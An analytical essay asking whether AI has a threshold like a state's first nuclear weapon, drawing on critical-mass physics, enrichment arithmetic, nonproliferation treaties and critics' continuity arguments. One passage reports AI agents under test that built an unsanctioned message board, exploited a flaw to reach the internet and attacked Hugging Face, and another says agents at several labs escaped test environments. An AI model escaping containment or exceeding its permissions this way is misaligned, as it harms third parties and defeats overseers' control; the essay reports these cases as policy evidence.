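# Does AI have an equivalent of the first nuclear weapon? Continuous capability growth and the search for a threshold

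## What does the comparison with the first nuclear weapon ask about AI?

Researchers and officials who write about governing artificial intelligence (AI) often take nuclear weapons as their precedent. Owning one nuclear weapon is very different from owning none. A state that could previously threaten a rival only with armies, blockades and conventional bombs can now threaten to destroy much of a city with a single device, and its rivals have to plan around that threat from then on. Strategists therefore tend to treat the first-weapon threshold, the passage from no weapon to one, as a bigger event than the passage from ten weapons to eleven. The question for AI is whether there is a point in its development at which possession itself changes a state's position, as a first bomb does. If there is, governments will want to know what lies beyond it and who is close. If each AI system is only somewhat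 better than the last, with no special change at any particular level, then some of the best-known nuclear agreements are poor models for AI.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions for lessons about AI. Some study the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first test in 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible but nobody had one. Others deal with strategy between rival powers, international agreements, or domestic safety regulation. Critics object that a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device while AI is a general-purpose technology, and that software is much harder to detect than uranium. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that most uses of the comparison do not require the two technologies to be closely alike. The comparison gives analysts a vocabulary for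 rivalry under extreme risk, helps them avoid arrangements that would fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously.

That finding deserves slightly less weight because Hatz counted only works that discuss a nuclear case and go on to recommend something for AI, which probably excluded papers arguing that nuclear weapons offer no lessons for AI. But her main point holds for the question of a threshold, because learning that AI has no equivalent of the first bomb would itself show governments which nuclear arrangements not to copy.

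### Why a bomb needs a minimum amount of material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2006* (2006) defines as material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The usual kinds are plutonium and uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. When the nucleus of a fissile atom absorbs a neutron, it usually splits in two and releases energy and two or three neutrons. Some of these neutrons split other nuclei. Others escape through the surface of the material or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split.

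Physicists summarise the result in the multiplication factor, k, which the European Nuclear Society defines as the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the previous generation. If N neutrons start the process, N × kⁿ are present after n generations. Starting from a million neutrons, about 43 remain after a thousand generations if k is 0.99, but there are about 21 billion if k is 1.01. Raising k by about 2 per cent, from just below 1 to just above it, turns a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing.

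Critical mass is the mass at which k reaches 1. A larger sphere has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes and k rises. The critical mass of a bare sphere is about 10 kg for plutonium-239 and about 50 kg for uranium-235. The kilogram that takes a sphere past this point is the same material as the kilograms before it. A weapon keeps its material below criticality until use, then fires one piece into another or compresses the material with explosives, which pushes k well above 1. The neutron population can then double 80 times in a millionth of a second, which by the panel's figures is enough to split one kilogram of material and release the energy of 18,000 tons of high explosive.

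The threshold is sharp in k, but the mass needed to reach it varies. According to the National Academies' *Physics and Technology of Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, compressing the material to twice its density cuts the critical mass to a quarter, and surrounding it with a layer that reflects neutrons back cuts it roughly in half. The United States has declassified the fact that 4 kg of plutonium is enough for an explosive device, which is less than half the bare critical mass. The amount of material a state needs for its first bomb therefore depends on its designers' skill.

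The amount of material needed for a bomb varies from designer to designer, so inspectors use a fixed figure called the significant quantity. It is set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civilian nuclear material in peaceful use. The 2022 edition of the IAEA Safeguards Glossary defines it as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235), or 8 kg of plutonium. The glossary notes that both figures allow for manufacturing losses and are not critical masses.

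These figures are conventions, and practical pressures help keep them in place. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money.

### One hidden weapon, or a few more

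Nuclear diplomacy has pursued two different tasks. One is nonproliferation, which tries to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons, mainly through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT). In the preamble, the parties state their belief that the spread of such weapons would make nuclear war more likely (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA). Parties without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them and accept IAEA inspection. The inspectors' goal at a facility is to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more, roughly enough material for one bomb, over an accounting period. An inspectorate that tracks 99 per cent of a country's material has therefore still failed if it misses enough for one weapon.

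Superpower arms limitation, by contrast, starts with countries that already have large arsenals. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. A treaty between such powers caps their arsenals. If one side hides ten warheads, it has violated the treaty but gained almost no new ability to harm the other.

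The uncertainty that the two governments tolerate shows how different this task is. In 2006 the International Panel on Fissile Materials could only estimate the world's stock of highly enriched uranium, most of it American and Russian, at between 1,400 and 2,000 metric tons. At 25 kg a weapon, the difference is enough for roughly 20,000 weapons. In a state with no bomb, uncertainty over enough uranium for one weapon would be a crisis. The panel did think that the United States and Russia would need better figures before they cut their arsenals much further, because ten hidden warheads matter far more when each side has twenty than when each has thousands. A large permitted arsenal makes some cheating tolerable, but under nonproliferation the permitted arsenal is zero.

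Negotiators ask for different standards of proof depending on whether a state already has nuclear weapons. If it has none, they want to detect the diversion of one weapon's worth of nuclear material in time to respond, while for states with arsenals they want verification adequate to detect militarily significant cheating.

Which task offers the better model for AI depends partly on whether AI has an equivalent of the first bomb. If it does, and no state has reached it, an agreement has to keep every party below that threshold, and one secret crossing defeats its purpose. This would be harder than what the NPT attempted, because the NPT let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, while an AI agreement would have to restrain the strongest states, which would be the ones nearest the threshold. If strategic value (how much a capability changes what a state can do to its rivals or prevent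 them from doing) instead rises in proportion to capability, an agreement could cap capability levels, and a party that cheated a little would gain only a little.

A threshold would not settle the matter by itself. If several rivals had already passed it, they would be bargaining over amounts, as the superpowers did. It also matters how many developers an agreement would have to cover and whether outsiders could see what those developers were doing.

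### What a state would possess

The AI counterpart of a weapon in the arsenal is a trained model. Developers produce one through a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on the training material. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Researchers measure a training run by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or elementary arithmetic steps, it takes.

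The leading AI models are called frontier models, a term with two meanings. The definition Hatz cites limits frontier AI to highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, uses "frontier" for whichever models score highest. Epoch AI's looser definition is better suited to this question, because using the first would already assume a level at which danger begins.

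Frontier models replace one another quickly. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to a separate count by Epoch AI. That four-month lag corresponds to about the difference in score between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

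None of this looks much like the first nuclear weapon. A state that had the world's best model for seven weeks did not visibly enter a new class of powers. But this evidence is weaker than it seems because it covers only the models that exist so far. All of them could fall short of a threshold, as every pile of uranium did before 1945, and the record of frequent small overtakings would look the same whether or not a threshold lies ahead.

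Possession also works differently, because each bomb needs its own fissile material, while copying a model takes only storage space, plus compute to run the copy. Several works in Hatz's review nonetheless treat compute as AI's equivalent of fissile material. Advanced chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so governments have something to control. Robichaud likewise considers computing resources the most likely choke point, comparable to highly enriched uranium and plutonium for bombs. But Hatz notes that chips, unlike fissile material, emit no radiation to help searchers find them, and that stealing or publishing a trained model's weights bypasses controls on the hardware used to train it.

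Physicists can calculate the mass at which a sphere of plutonium goes critical, but there is no comparable theory for calculating the amount of compute at which a model starts to change the balance of power between states. Many critics of the comparison begin with this difference.

### Four things that "discrete" can describe

Arguments over whether AI progress is "discrete" often go wrong because the word can describe four different things. These nearly coincided in the nuclear case but may not in AI, where evidence about one can be almost useless for judging another.

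There may be a jump in measured capability, meaning what a system can do on tests and tasks. Nuclear explosives made such a jump. The first three weapons each had a yield between 10,000 and 20,000 tons of TNT, and fission releases about a hundred million times as much energy per atom as an ordinary chemical reaction. The AI equivalent would be a model that scored far above what the trend in earlier models had led people to expect.

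In a jump in the growth rate, capability has no gap but starts to climb much faster at some moment. The number of neutrons behaves this way when k crosses 1. An observer who measured only that number would notice nothing at the instant of crossing, because the change appears only in the growth that follows. For AI, the usual candidate is the point at which AI systems take over the work of AI researchers and each generation helps to build the next.

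Strategic value can jump while capability does not. A state that produces weapon-grade uranium at a steady rate sees its stock grow in a straight line, yet most of the change in what it can threaten arrives with the last few kilograms before the first bomb. Write C for capability and V for strategic value. Over a short period the change in V is roughly the change in C multiplied by the slope of V against C:

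ΔV ≈ (dV/dC) × ΔC

A large ΔV can come from a large improvement or from a steep slope. A model slightly better than its predecessor at finding flaws in military networks might turn an attack that narrowly fails into one that works, but a huge gain on mathematics problems might leave a state no more able to harm or resist its rivals. Here, *step change* means a large change in strategic value, or in its rate of growth, over a small range of capability or a short time. Smooth curves on AI tests are direct evidence about C, but they are little evidence about V unless we also know something about the slope.

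Finally, people draw some lines by law or convention, such as the 20 per cent boundary for highly enriched uranium. The bare critical mass of uranium falls smoothly as enrichment rises, from more than 780 kg at just under 20 per cent to about 185 kg at 45 per cent, with no jump at 20 per cent. But the IAEA's significant quantity drops there from 75 kg of contained uranium-235 to 25 kg, so inspectors must treat a state's stock differently once it crosses the boundary. Governments could draw a similar line for AI at a chosen number of FLOP, or at a score on a test of dangerous skills, without first showing that capability jumps at that point. They would have to defend the choice against people who wanted it higher or lower, and the cost of enforcement would be part of the argument, as it was with the 8 kg of plutonium.

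## Why do critics say AI has no first bomb?

The critics' objection is about strategic value, although much of their supporting argument concerns capability. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, state it most directly. Their 2025 paper, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, lists three differences between the technologies. AI has far more uses than nuclear fission, it has no ingredient that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium, and its value to a state varies with how well it performs, whereas a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't.

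### Old bombs and old engines

To support the last of these claims, Horowitz and Kahn consider what a state gains from a poor version of each technology. Even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon, they write, has enormous consequences for international politics. A state that copied the 1945 bomb today would still force its neighbours to rewrite their war plans, while a copy of a 1945 fighter aircraft would have little military value. Horowitz and Kahn group AI with more ordinary technologies such as aircraft carriers, machine guns, combustion engines and electricity. The record so far fits their view, since a government that acquired a model of GPT-4's quality now would not alarm other governments.

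A nuclear bomb can destroy a city whether or not the other side has better bombs, but the value of an AI system that breaks into computer networks depends on the systems defending them. Such a system can still give its first owner a sudden advantage if the owner's lead grows large enough for the defence to fail. Obsolete models provide little evidence about whether this could happen, because the advantage would belong to the newest model and might last only until rivals caught up.

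Engines improved by degrees, but an aeroplane can't take off until its engine delivers enough power for its weight, so one small improvement separated a machine that flew from one that stayed on the ground. Crossing that threshold gave nobody an immediate military advantage. Air forces mattered only after years of better aircraft, trained pilots and new tactics. The example therefore supports Horowitz and Kahn's conclusion, but it also shows that capability can jump while strategic value climbs slowly. It leaves open whether strategic value can also jump when capability improves gradually.

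Critics cite the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 on Natanz and Fordow, where Iran enriched uranium, as evidence that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't. The strikes do show how much a state's rivals will risk to prevent a first bomb. But Iran had no bomb then, and its position had already changed because it was getting close to one, which is hard to reconcile with such a sharp division.

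### The bomb as a milestone

In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the first nuclear bomb. Both have long criticised exaggerated claims about AI. AGI is roughly an AI system that matches or beats people at most kinds of mental work, and companies such as OpenAI have made it their explicit goal. Narayanan and Kapoor think the bomb made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project because it was observable and had an immediate impact. They expect that AGI will not be observable in this way and will not have an immediate impact.

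Observability is the simpler of these tests. Anyone who watches a nuclear explosion can see that the bomb works. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the reception of o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, called it a "jagged" AGI, meaning very strong at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. Other observers saw only marginal improvement.

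Critics don't expect a better definition to settle such disputes. OpenAI's 2018 definition required systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but people could check that only after AI had spread through the economy, long after the invention. A definition could instead require that a system truly understand or reason, but researchers have no agreed way to measure this. If the definition is a set of test scores, developers will train for the tests and may produce a system that passes them without being much use.

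This is a good argument against announcing AGI or writing the word into a treaty, but a weaker one against a step change in strategic value. Calling a system AGI is a judgement about its performance across a vast range of tasks, while a strategic threshold could depend on a narrow capability. A government whose AI system could reliably disable a rival's air defences would learn that from its own trials, without first deciding whether the system was generally intelligent. A change can also be large but hard to see, and whether rivals could detect an AI threshold in practice is a separate empirical question.

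The bomb had an immediate impact because it contributed to a quick end to the Second World War and then reordered world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect nothing comparable on the day somebody builds AGI. Firms would still have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments would have to settle the rules. This process took decades for electricity, computers and the internet. Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 per cent a year and was remarkable because it continued for decades. They also doubt that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the others, since hundreds of thousands of specialists in private companies know how to build these systems and the knowledge spreads quickly.

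*Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, raises a related objection. It compares AI to nuclear winter, the long cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, rather than to the blast itself. It also warns that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous behaviour of the nuclear arms race, and that people who apply it to AI could repeat that behaviour. If governments believe that the first to cross a line wins everything, they have a reason to race whether or not the line exists.

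The evidence for slow adoption is mostly about whole economies, but a state's strategic position can change without its whole economy changing. Very few people in the United States had anything to do with operating the first atomic bombs. An intelligence agency could use a much better tool for breaking into networks long before hospitals and insurance firms had learned to use AI. This is one of the main replies that *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes to a longer article by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*. The paper, by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario AI 2027, argues that the most eager adopters set the pace. In the group's scenario, the adopters who matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. We can't infer how fast those three would move from the growth figures of past technologies.

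### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also defend their view by distinguishing capability from power. Capability is an AI system's capacity to solve specified tasks correctly. Power is the ability to change the environment, which depends on what people connect the system to and allow it to do. They illustrate this with a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. His description includes capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software, but also acting on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments, which a system can do only if somebody gives it access.

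They therefore see no critical level of capability at which people must lose control, because people can keep AI as a supervised tool however capable it becomes. They expect businesses to have strong reasons not to deploy AI without oversight, and want regulation to add to those reasons where necessary.

Separating an AI system's capability from its power answers worries about losing control of AI better than worries about rival states. A government that wants an advantage over an enemy may choose to give its systems more access, and it could do so quickly. If a military kept a capable model in a sealed laboratory for a year and then connected it to its cyber forces, the model's strategic value could rise enormously overnight with no change in its capability. The separation therefore removes one reason to expect a sudden change, that capability alone would cause it automatically, but introduces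 another, the decision to deploy.

Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the nuclear comparison useful because it draws attention to individuals with enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But Congress can impeach a president, and officers can refuse an unlawful launch order, while AI executives have no democratic mandate and answer mainly to investors. AI also causes harm less directly, when people misuse a model after its release. On this account, the decisive moment would be the release of a model, which has no close parallel in the history of the bomb.

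Gibbons also compares how well the owners of each technology can control it. The US Department of Defense uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. AI companies, by contrast, make money by distributing their models as widely and quickly as they can. Even models that a company means to contain may not stay contained. Her example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in a supposedly sealed environment. The agents set up an unsanctioned message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and used a weakness in the system to reach the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for their task.

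OpenAI had not given the agents permission to do this. People choose the environment, but a system that is good at finding flaws can get access that nobody chose to give it. This complicates the claim that power depends on human design, because capability also has some influence. One case is not enough to tell how much. Gibbons thinks better guardrails would help, and she recommends stricter test environments.

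### Missing lines and missing shocks

Other critics argue that AI lacks the features that helped governments manage the nuclear threshold. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, say that the nuclear field has hard lines between peaceful and military use. A country can run a light-water reactor on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to preserve this separation. AI has no such line. A system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and nothing about its construction marks it as peaceful or military.

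The critics overstate how sharp the line is between civilian and military nuclear technology. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to make new reactor fuel, some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium, and the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Governments drew part of the line through agreements and inspections, but they could base it on physical quantities, such as the percentage of uranium-235. Any equivalent for AI would have to separate uses of the same model, and Klyman and Piliero point out that people can remove a model's safeguards cheaply by training it a little further.

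In a table of differences, Klyman and Piliero also write that AI "has advantages that don't plateau." The advantage from nuclear weapons did plateau for the superpowers, whose arsenals were so large that ten more warheads added almost nothing. If AI has no plateau, a state that is already far ahead still gains from getting further ahead. This claim concerns high levels of capability, whereas Horowitz and Kahn's concerns low levels, and it doesn't rule out a steep rise in advantage in between. But it makes AI harder to treat like the superpower arsenals, because a party that cheated by a small amount would gain from it at any level.

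Several critics writing in autumn 2026 pointed to other differences. A September article in Foreign Affairs, republished in Russian by the news site Minval Politika, notes that states built the bomb and still control it, while private companies build most AI. It adds that AI has had no decisive moment like the use of the bomb in 1945, the kind of event that turns fear into political action. AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had by then got out of their test environments, but those incidents caused no large-scale damage and most people never felt them. This is a different sense in which AI lacks a first bomb, since a public shock and a change in the balance of power could each occur without the other.

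The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects to the comfort people take from comparing AI with the nuclear arms race, since they already know that governments managed that race. His objection also applies to critics who compare AI with electricity, which also turned out well. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first.

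### The argument in steps

Horowitz and Kahn and Narayanan and Kapoor reach their conclusions by different routes, but the continuity objection they share comes to this:

1. A state's first nuclear weapon, even a crude one, changes its strategic position at once.
2. AI capability rises a little from each model to the next, and no level of it has special significance.
3. A small gain in capability brings a state only a small gain in strategic value.
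4. So no AI model will change its owner's position as a first bomb does.
5. An agreement designed to keep every party below a first-weapon threshold is therefore the wrong kind for AI.

The weak premise in the critics' argument is that small gains in capability bring only small gains in strategic value. Smooth test scores can't establish this, because they measure capability and not strategic value. Horowitz and Kahn support the premise by listing older technologies for which it seems to hold. That list is reasonable evidence about a typical technology but poor evidence about an unusual one. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the premise on the grounds that people decide how much power to give an AI system and that organisations change slowly. Their argument is strongest for the civilian economy and weakest for a government in a hurry. Neither these critics nor their opponents have measured how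 much strategic value changes with capability.

### What the critics concede

Horowitz and Kahn allow that a breakthrough in superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could bring a binary effect if it gave its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, but they regard superintelligence as an ambiguous and unproven idea. They also say that AI is valuable to a state before it reaches that level, which makes acquiring it different in kind from acquiring nuclear weapons. But value below a threshold doesn't show that there is no threshold. A uranium programme, for example, can fuel power stations and give a government something to bargain with before it produces a bomb. The early value of AI does make restraint a greater sacrifice, since a limit set well below the threshold would deprive every party of useful technology.

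Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can speed up AI research without limit, because data collection, computing costs and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas would all slow it down. But they concede that they could be wrong and that recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems, which build better ones in turn) might be possible. They say it might bring "some discontinuities in impact" even if most of the economy adopted the results slowly, so they want early warning systems for it. They also note that AGI could arrive while recursive self-improvement was still far off, or the other way round. Recursive self-improvement could therefore be a milestone even if, as they argue, AGI is not.

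Gibbons, too, suggests strict guardrails on recursive self-improvement, and says that if advanced models pose the existential threat some experts claim, their developers should guard them as carefully as states guard nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero concede, without developing the point, that nuclear weapons and AI are similar in that both can cause mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. A state with that ability is in a very different position from one without it, so at some point in AI development a state would have to acquire it.

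These concessions make the disagreement much narrower than the slogan "continuous, not binary" suggests. The critics accept that one process might produce a sudden change, but they doubt that the change will happen soon, or at all.

### A steep slope is still continuous

The AI Futures Project agrees that capability rises continuously. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's role in AI research would probably increase gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins, the group's members replied that they agreed and that "there are no discontinuities in our model." Exponential curves are continuous, and so are superexponential ones, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The group compares such growth to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart differ very little in height but the slope is still dangerous to ski down.

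Some invented numbers show why the steepness matters between rivals. Suppose that the capability of the best AI systems, on some scale where doubling makes sense, doubles every twelve months, and that a rival is six months behind. If d is the doubling time and L is the lag, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d) = 2^(6/12) ≈ 1.4

If the doubling time then falls smoothly to one month and stays there for half a year, with the rival still six months behind, the factor becomes 2^6, or 64. The small advantage has become a very large one, even though capability never jumped and the rival's lag stayed at six months.

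The group expects a loop of this kind to begin within two to ten years, and its reply depends mostly on that forecast. If doubling times don't shrink much, growth stays gradual and the critics' comparison with engines and electricity remains a good one. The group also has to show that a lead of 64 to 1 would let a state do something to its rivals that a lead of 1.4 to 1 would not, which is again a question about strategic value.

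Even if the group is right on both counts, AI would resemble the first bomb only in part. Rapid but continuous growth has no natural threshold, so negotiators would have to choose one by convention. They would have little room for error, because a party that hid a few months of progress during that growth could gain far more than a superpower gained by hiding ten warheads.

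## How sharp a threshold was the first bomb itself?

Horowitz and Kahn contrast AI with nuclear weapons partly on the historical claim that a state either has the bomb or doesn't. If the bomb's threshold was blurred, the contrast is weaker.

### Explosive power and critical mass

*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) separates two things people may mean when they call the bomb's arrival sudden. The first is the historical jump in explosive power. Until 1940, even the strongest explosives were less than twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. By 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 the figure had reached 5 million. The 1945 figure comes from the Nagasaki bomb, which weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of roughly 21,000 tonnes of TNT.

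Or they may mean the moment a single pile reaches critical mass, after which the chain reaction runs much faster than the people who assembled the pile can act. Writers who expect sudden progress in AI, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, have used this event as an analogy. In their view, researchers could keep making AI more intelligent with little effect until it became good enough to improve itself, after which it would improve faster than they could keep up with.

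Grace argues that the jump in explosive power does not support this story. It happened because weapon designers switched from chemical to nuclear energy, a much stronger natural source, with nothing in between. Older explosives also worked by chain reactions, so the chain reaction was not new. She sees no obvious equivalent in AI of switching to a source thousands of times stronger.

She also considers whether critical mass caused the historical jump, since the need for a minimum quantity of fissile material might explain why nobody ever built a weak nuclear bomb. The timing means it could explain at most a tiny part of the jump. Nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first explosion. Even if nuclear weapons had gradually grown stronger over that period, each year would have brought about a thousand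 years of progress at the earlier rate.

This removes one reason to expect AI to advance abruptly, but it isn't evidence that AI will advance gradually. The comparison with critical mass could still hold if AI research feeds on its own results, as a chain reaction does, and we can't find out whether it does by studying uranium.

The ratio of 4,500 also exaggerates how much the bomb changed what an air force could do to a city. On the night of 9 March 1945, about 280 American bombers set fire to Tokyo and killed roughly 100,000 people, which is within the range of estimates for Hiroshima. The atomic bomb allowed one aircraft to do the work of hundreds, but it increased total destructive power enormously only once there were many bombs.

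### How gradually the uranium gets there

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, while fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 per cent and weapon-grade uranium more than 90 per cent. Enrichment plants raise the concentration by removing uranium-238. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, which pushes the slightly heavier uranium-238 outwards and leaves the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. Because this gain is so small, engineers chain hundreds or thousands of centrifuges together.

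Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of depleted waste, the work is

SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that material. The physicist John Holdren works through several cases in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), assuming that 0.3 per cent uranium-235 remains in the waste. Making 1 kg of uranium at 93 per cent, the level often cited as ideal for a weapon, takes 202 SWU from natural uranium. Starting from reactor fuel at 5 per cent, it takes only 58 SWU and 19.7 kg of fuel. Each kilogram of that fuel had already absorbed 7.29 SWU, so the plant had done 19.7 × 7.29 ≈ 144 SWU of the work beforehand, or 71 per cent of the total.

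The third row below gives the result of the same formula for 20 per cent uranium. It agrees with the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021), which says that about 90 per cent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade has already been made at that level.

| Starting material (share of uranium-235) | Needed for 1 kg at 93% | Work remaining | Share of work already done |
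|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 232 kg | 202 SWU | 0% |
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 19.7 kg | 58 SWU | 71% |
| 20% | 4.7 kg | 20 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 1.55 kg | 5.3 SWU | 97% |

Much of the work of enriching uranium comes early, as a count of atoms shows. The Washington Institute's *The Uranium Enrichment Process* (2023) starts with 993 atoms of uranium-238 for every 7 of uranium-235. Removing 860 of the uranium-238 atoms raises the share of uranium-235 to 5 per cent. Removing another 105 raises it to 20 per cent, another 23 to nearly 60 per cent, and another 4 to almost 90 per cent.

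The uranium does not change abruptly at any of these levels, and even the level at which enrichment stops is partly a choice. Holdren notes that uranium enriched to 60 per cent will explode without further enrichment. Using it in place of the same mass of 93 per cent uranium in a fairly simple weapon designed for the latter would cut the yield from 10–15 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) to 2.5–4 kilotons, which would still devastate a large area.

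Iran shows how close a state can get to a weapon without having one. Before June 2025 it held about 440 kg of uranium at 60 per cent, which had taken some 55,000 SWU to produce. By Holdren's figures, raising all of it to 93 per cent would have taken about 1,500 SWU more and provided enough for 11 to 14 weapons. He cites estimates that Iran's centrifuges could do 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, so in theory this last step would have taken five to nine days at full capacity. In practice it would have taken longer, because engineers would first have had to rearrange the machines. Iran would then have had to build the weapons, which estimates suggest would have taken between a month and a year.

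### Who counts as having the bomb?

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. A test is a natural marker, because an explosion of several kilotons is public and hard to dispute. But a state can have a bomb without testing one. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested that design.

Israel has never officially acknowledged its arsenal. Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*, writes that Israel probably had operational weapons by 1973, and perhaps by 1967, but has apparently never tested one. Hamidi (2025), in *The Puzzle of Nuclear Status*, holds that Israel tested one secretly in September 1979, though governments have not officially recognised the event as a test.

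India's first nuclear explosion was public, but the plausible dates for its first bomb span a quarter of a century. India set off a device in 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. The yield was disappointing, perhaps 2 to 4 kilotons, and Indian scientists wanted another test before putting weapons into service. Jo and Gartzke's dataset on the spread of nuclear weapons records no Indian weapons production until the late 1980s. One scholar whom Hamidi cites prefers 1986, when India could have used nuclear weapons in a war. India's leaders ordered weapon tests in 1998, and Hymans says that even then the country needed at least another year's work before it had a usable force.

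In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert and pressed it to stop. South Africa had not yet made any highly enriched uranium. It held no test, but it built six warheads in secret and dismantled them in 1989.

Because tests miss such cases, many analysts moved the threshold back to when a state has one significant quantity of fissile material. Hymans thinks this was a mistake, and his main evidence is North Korea. In 1993 American intelligence judged it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or two weapons. In 2008 North Korea handed over about 18,000 pages of technical records, which reportedly showed that it had taken no plutonium from its reactor before 1992. Its first test, in 2006, produced less than 1 kiloton. Fissile material is hard for outsiders to count, and a state that has enough may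 still fail to build a working bomb.

Using fissile material as the marker also counts states that have shown no sign of wanting a weapon. Japan has been able to separate plutonium since the 1970s and could probably build a weapon within months. Hymans would keep the test as the main marker and ask which states have reason to skip it. His starting hypothesis is that civilian-run programmes will almost always test first, while military-run ones sometimes won't, because secrecy preserves the chance of a surprise attack.

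Specialists use the term nuclear latency for Japan's condition of having the means to build a weapon quickly without having built one. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) reserves "latency" for states that acquired the means through a peaceful programme, with no plan for a weapon, and uses "hedging" for states that deliberately keep the option open. It defines a threshold state as one that could make at least one device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. A state can remain at this stage for years, as India did, and passes the threshold when it has made the core and other components of a weapon, even if nobody has assembled them.

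A state in that zone can already benefit from its position. While Sweden was exploring a weapon in the 1950s, it obtained American help with civilian nuclear energy and a tacit promise of protection. The strongest form of this benefit is what the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann calls latent nuclear deterrence. He argues that countries can discourage attacks without building the bomb (War on the Rocks, 2026).

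How much difference a weapon makes also depends on who owns it. Hamidi quotes the political scientist Alexander Wendt's remark that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones.

### Four years of monopoly

The United States should have gained the most from a first bomb, because it had the world's only nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949. According to declassified figures, it had 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Few of the early ones were ready for use. In April 1947 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that the country had no assembled bombs.

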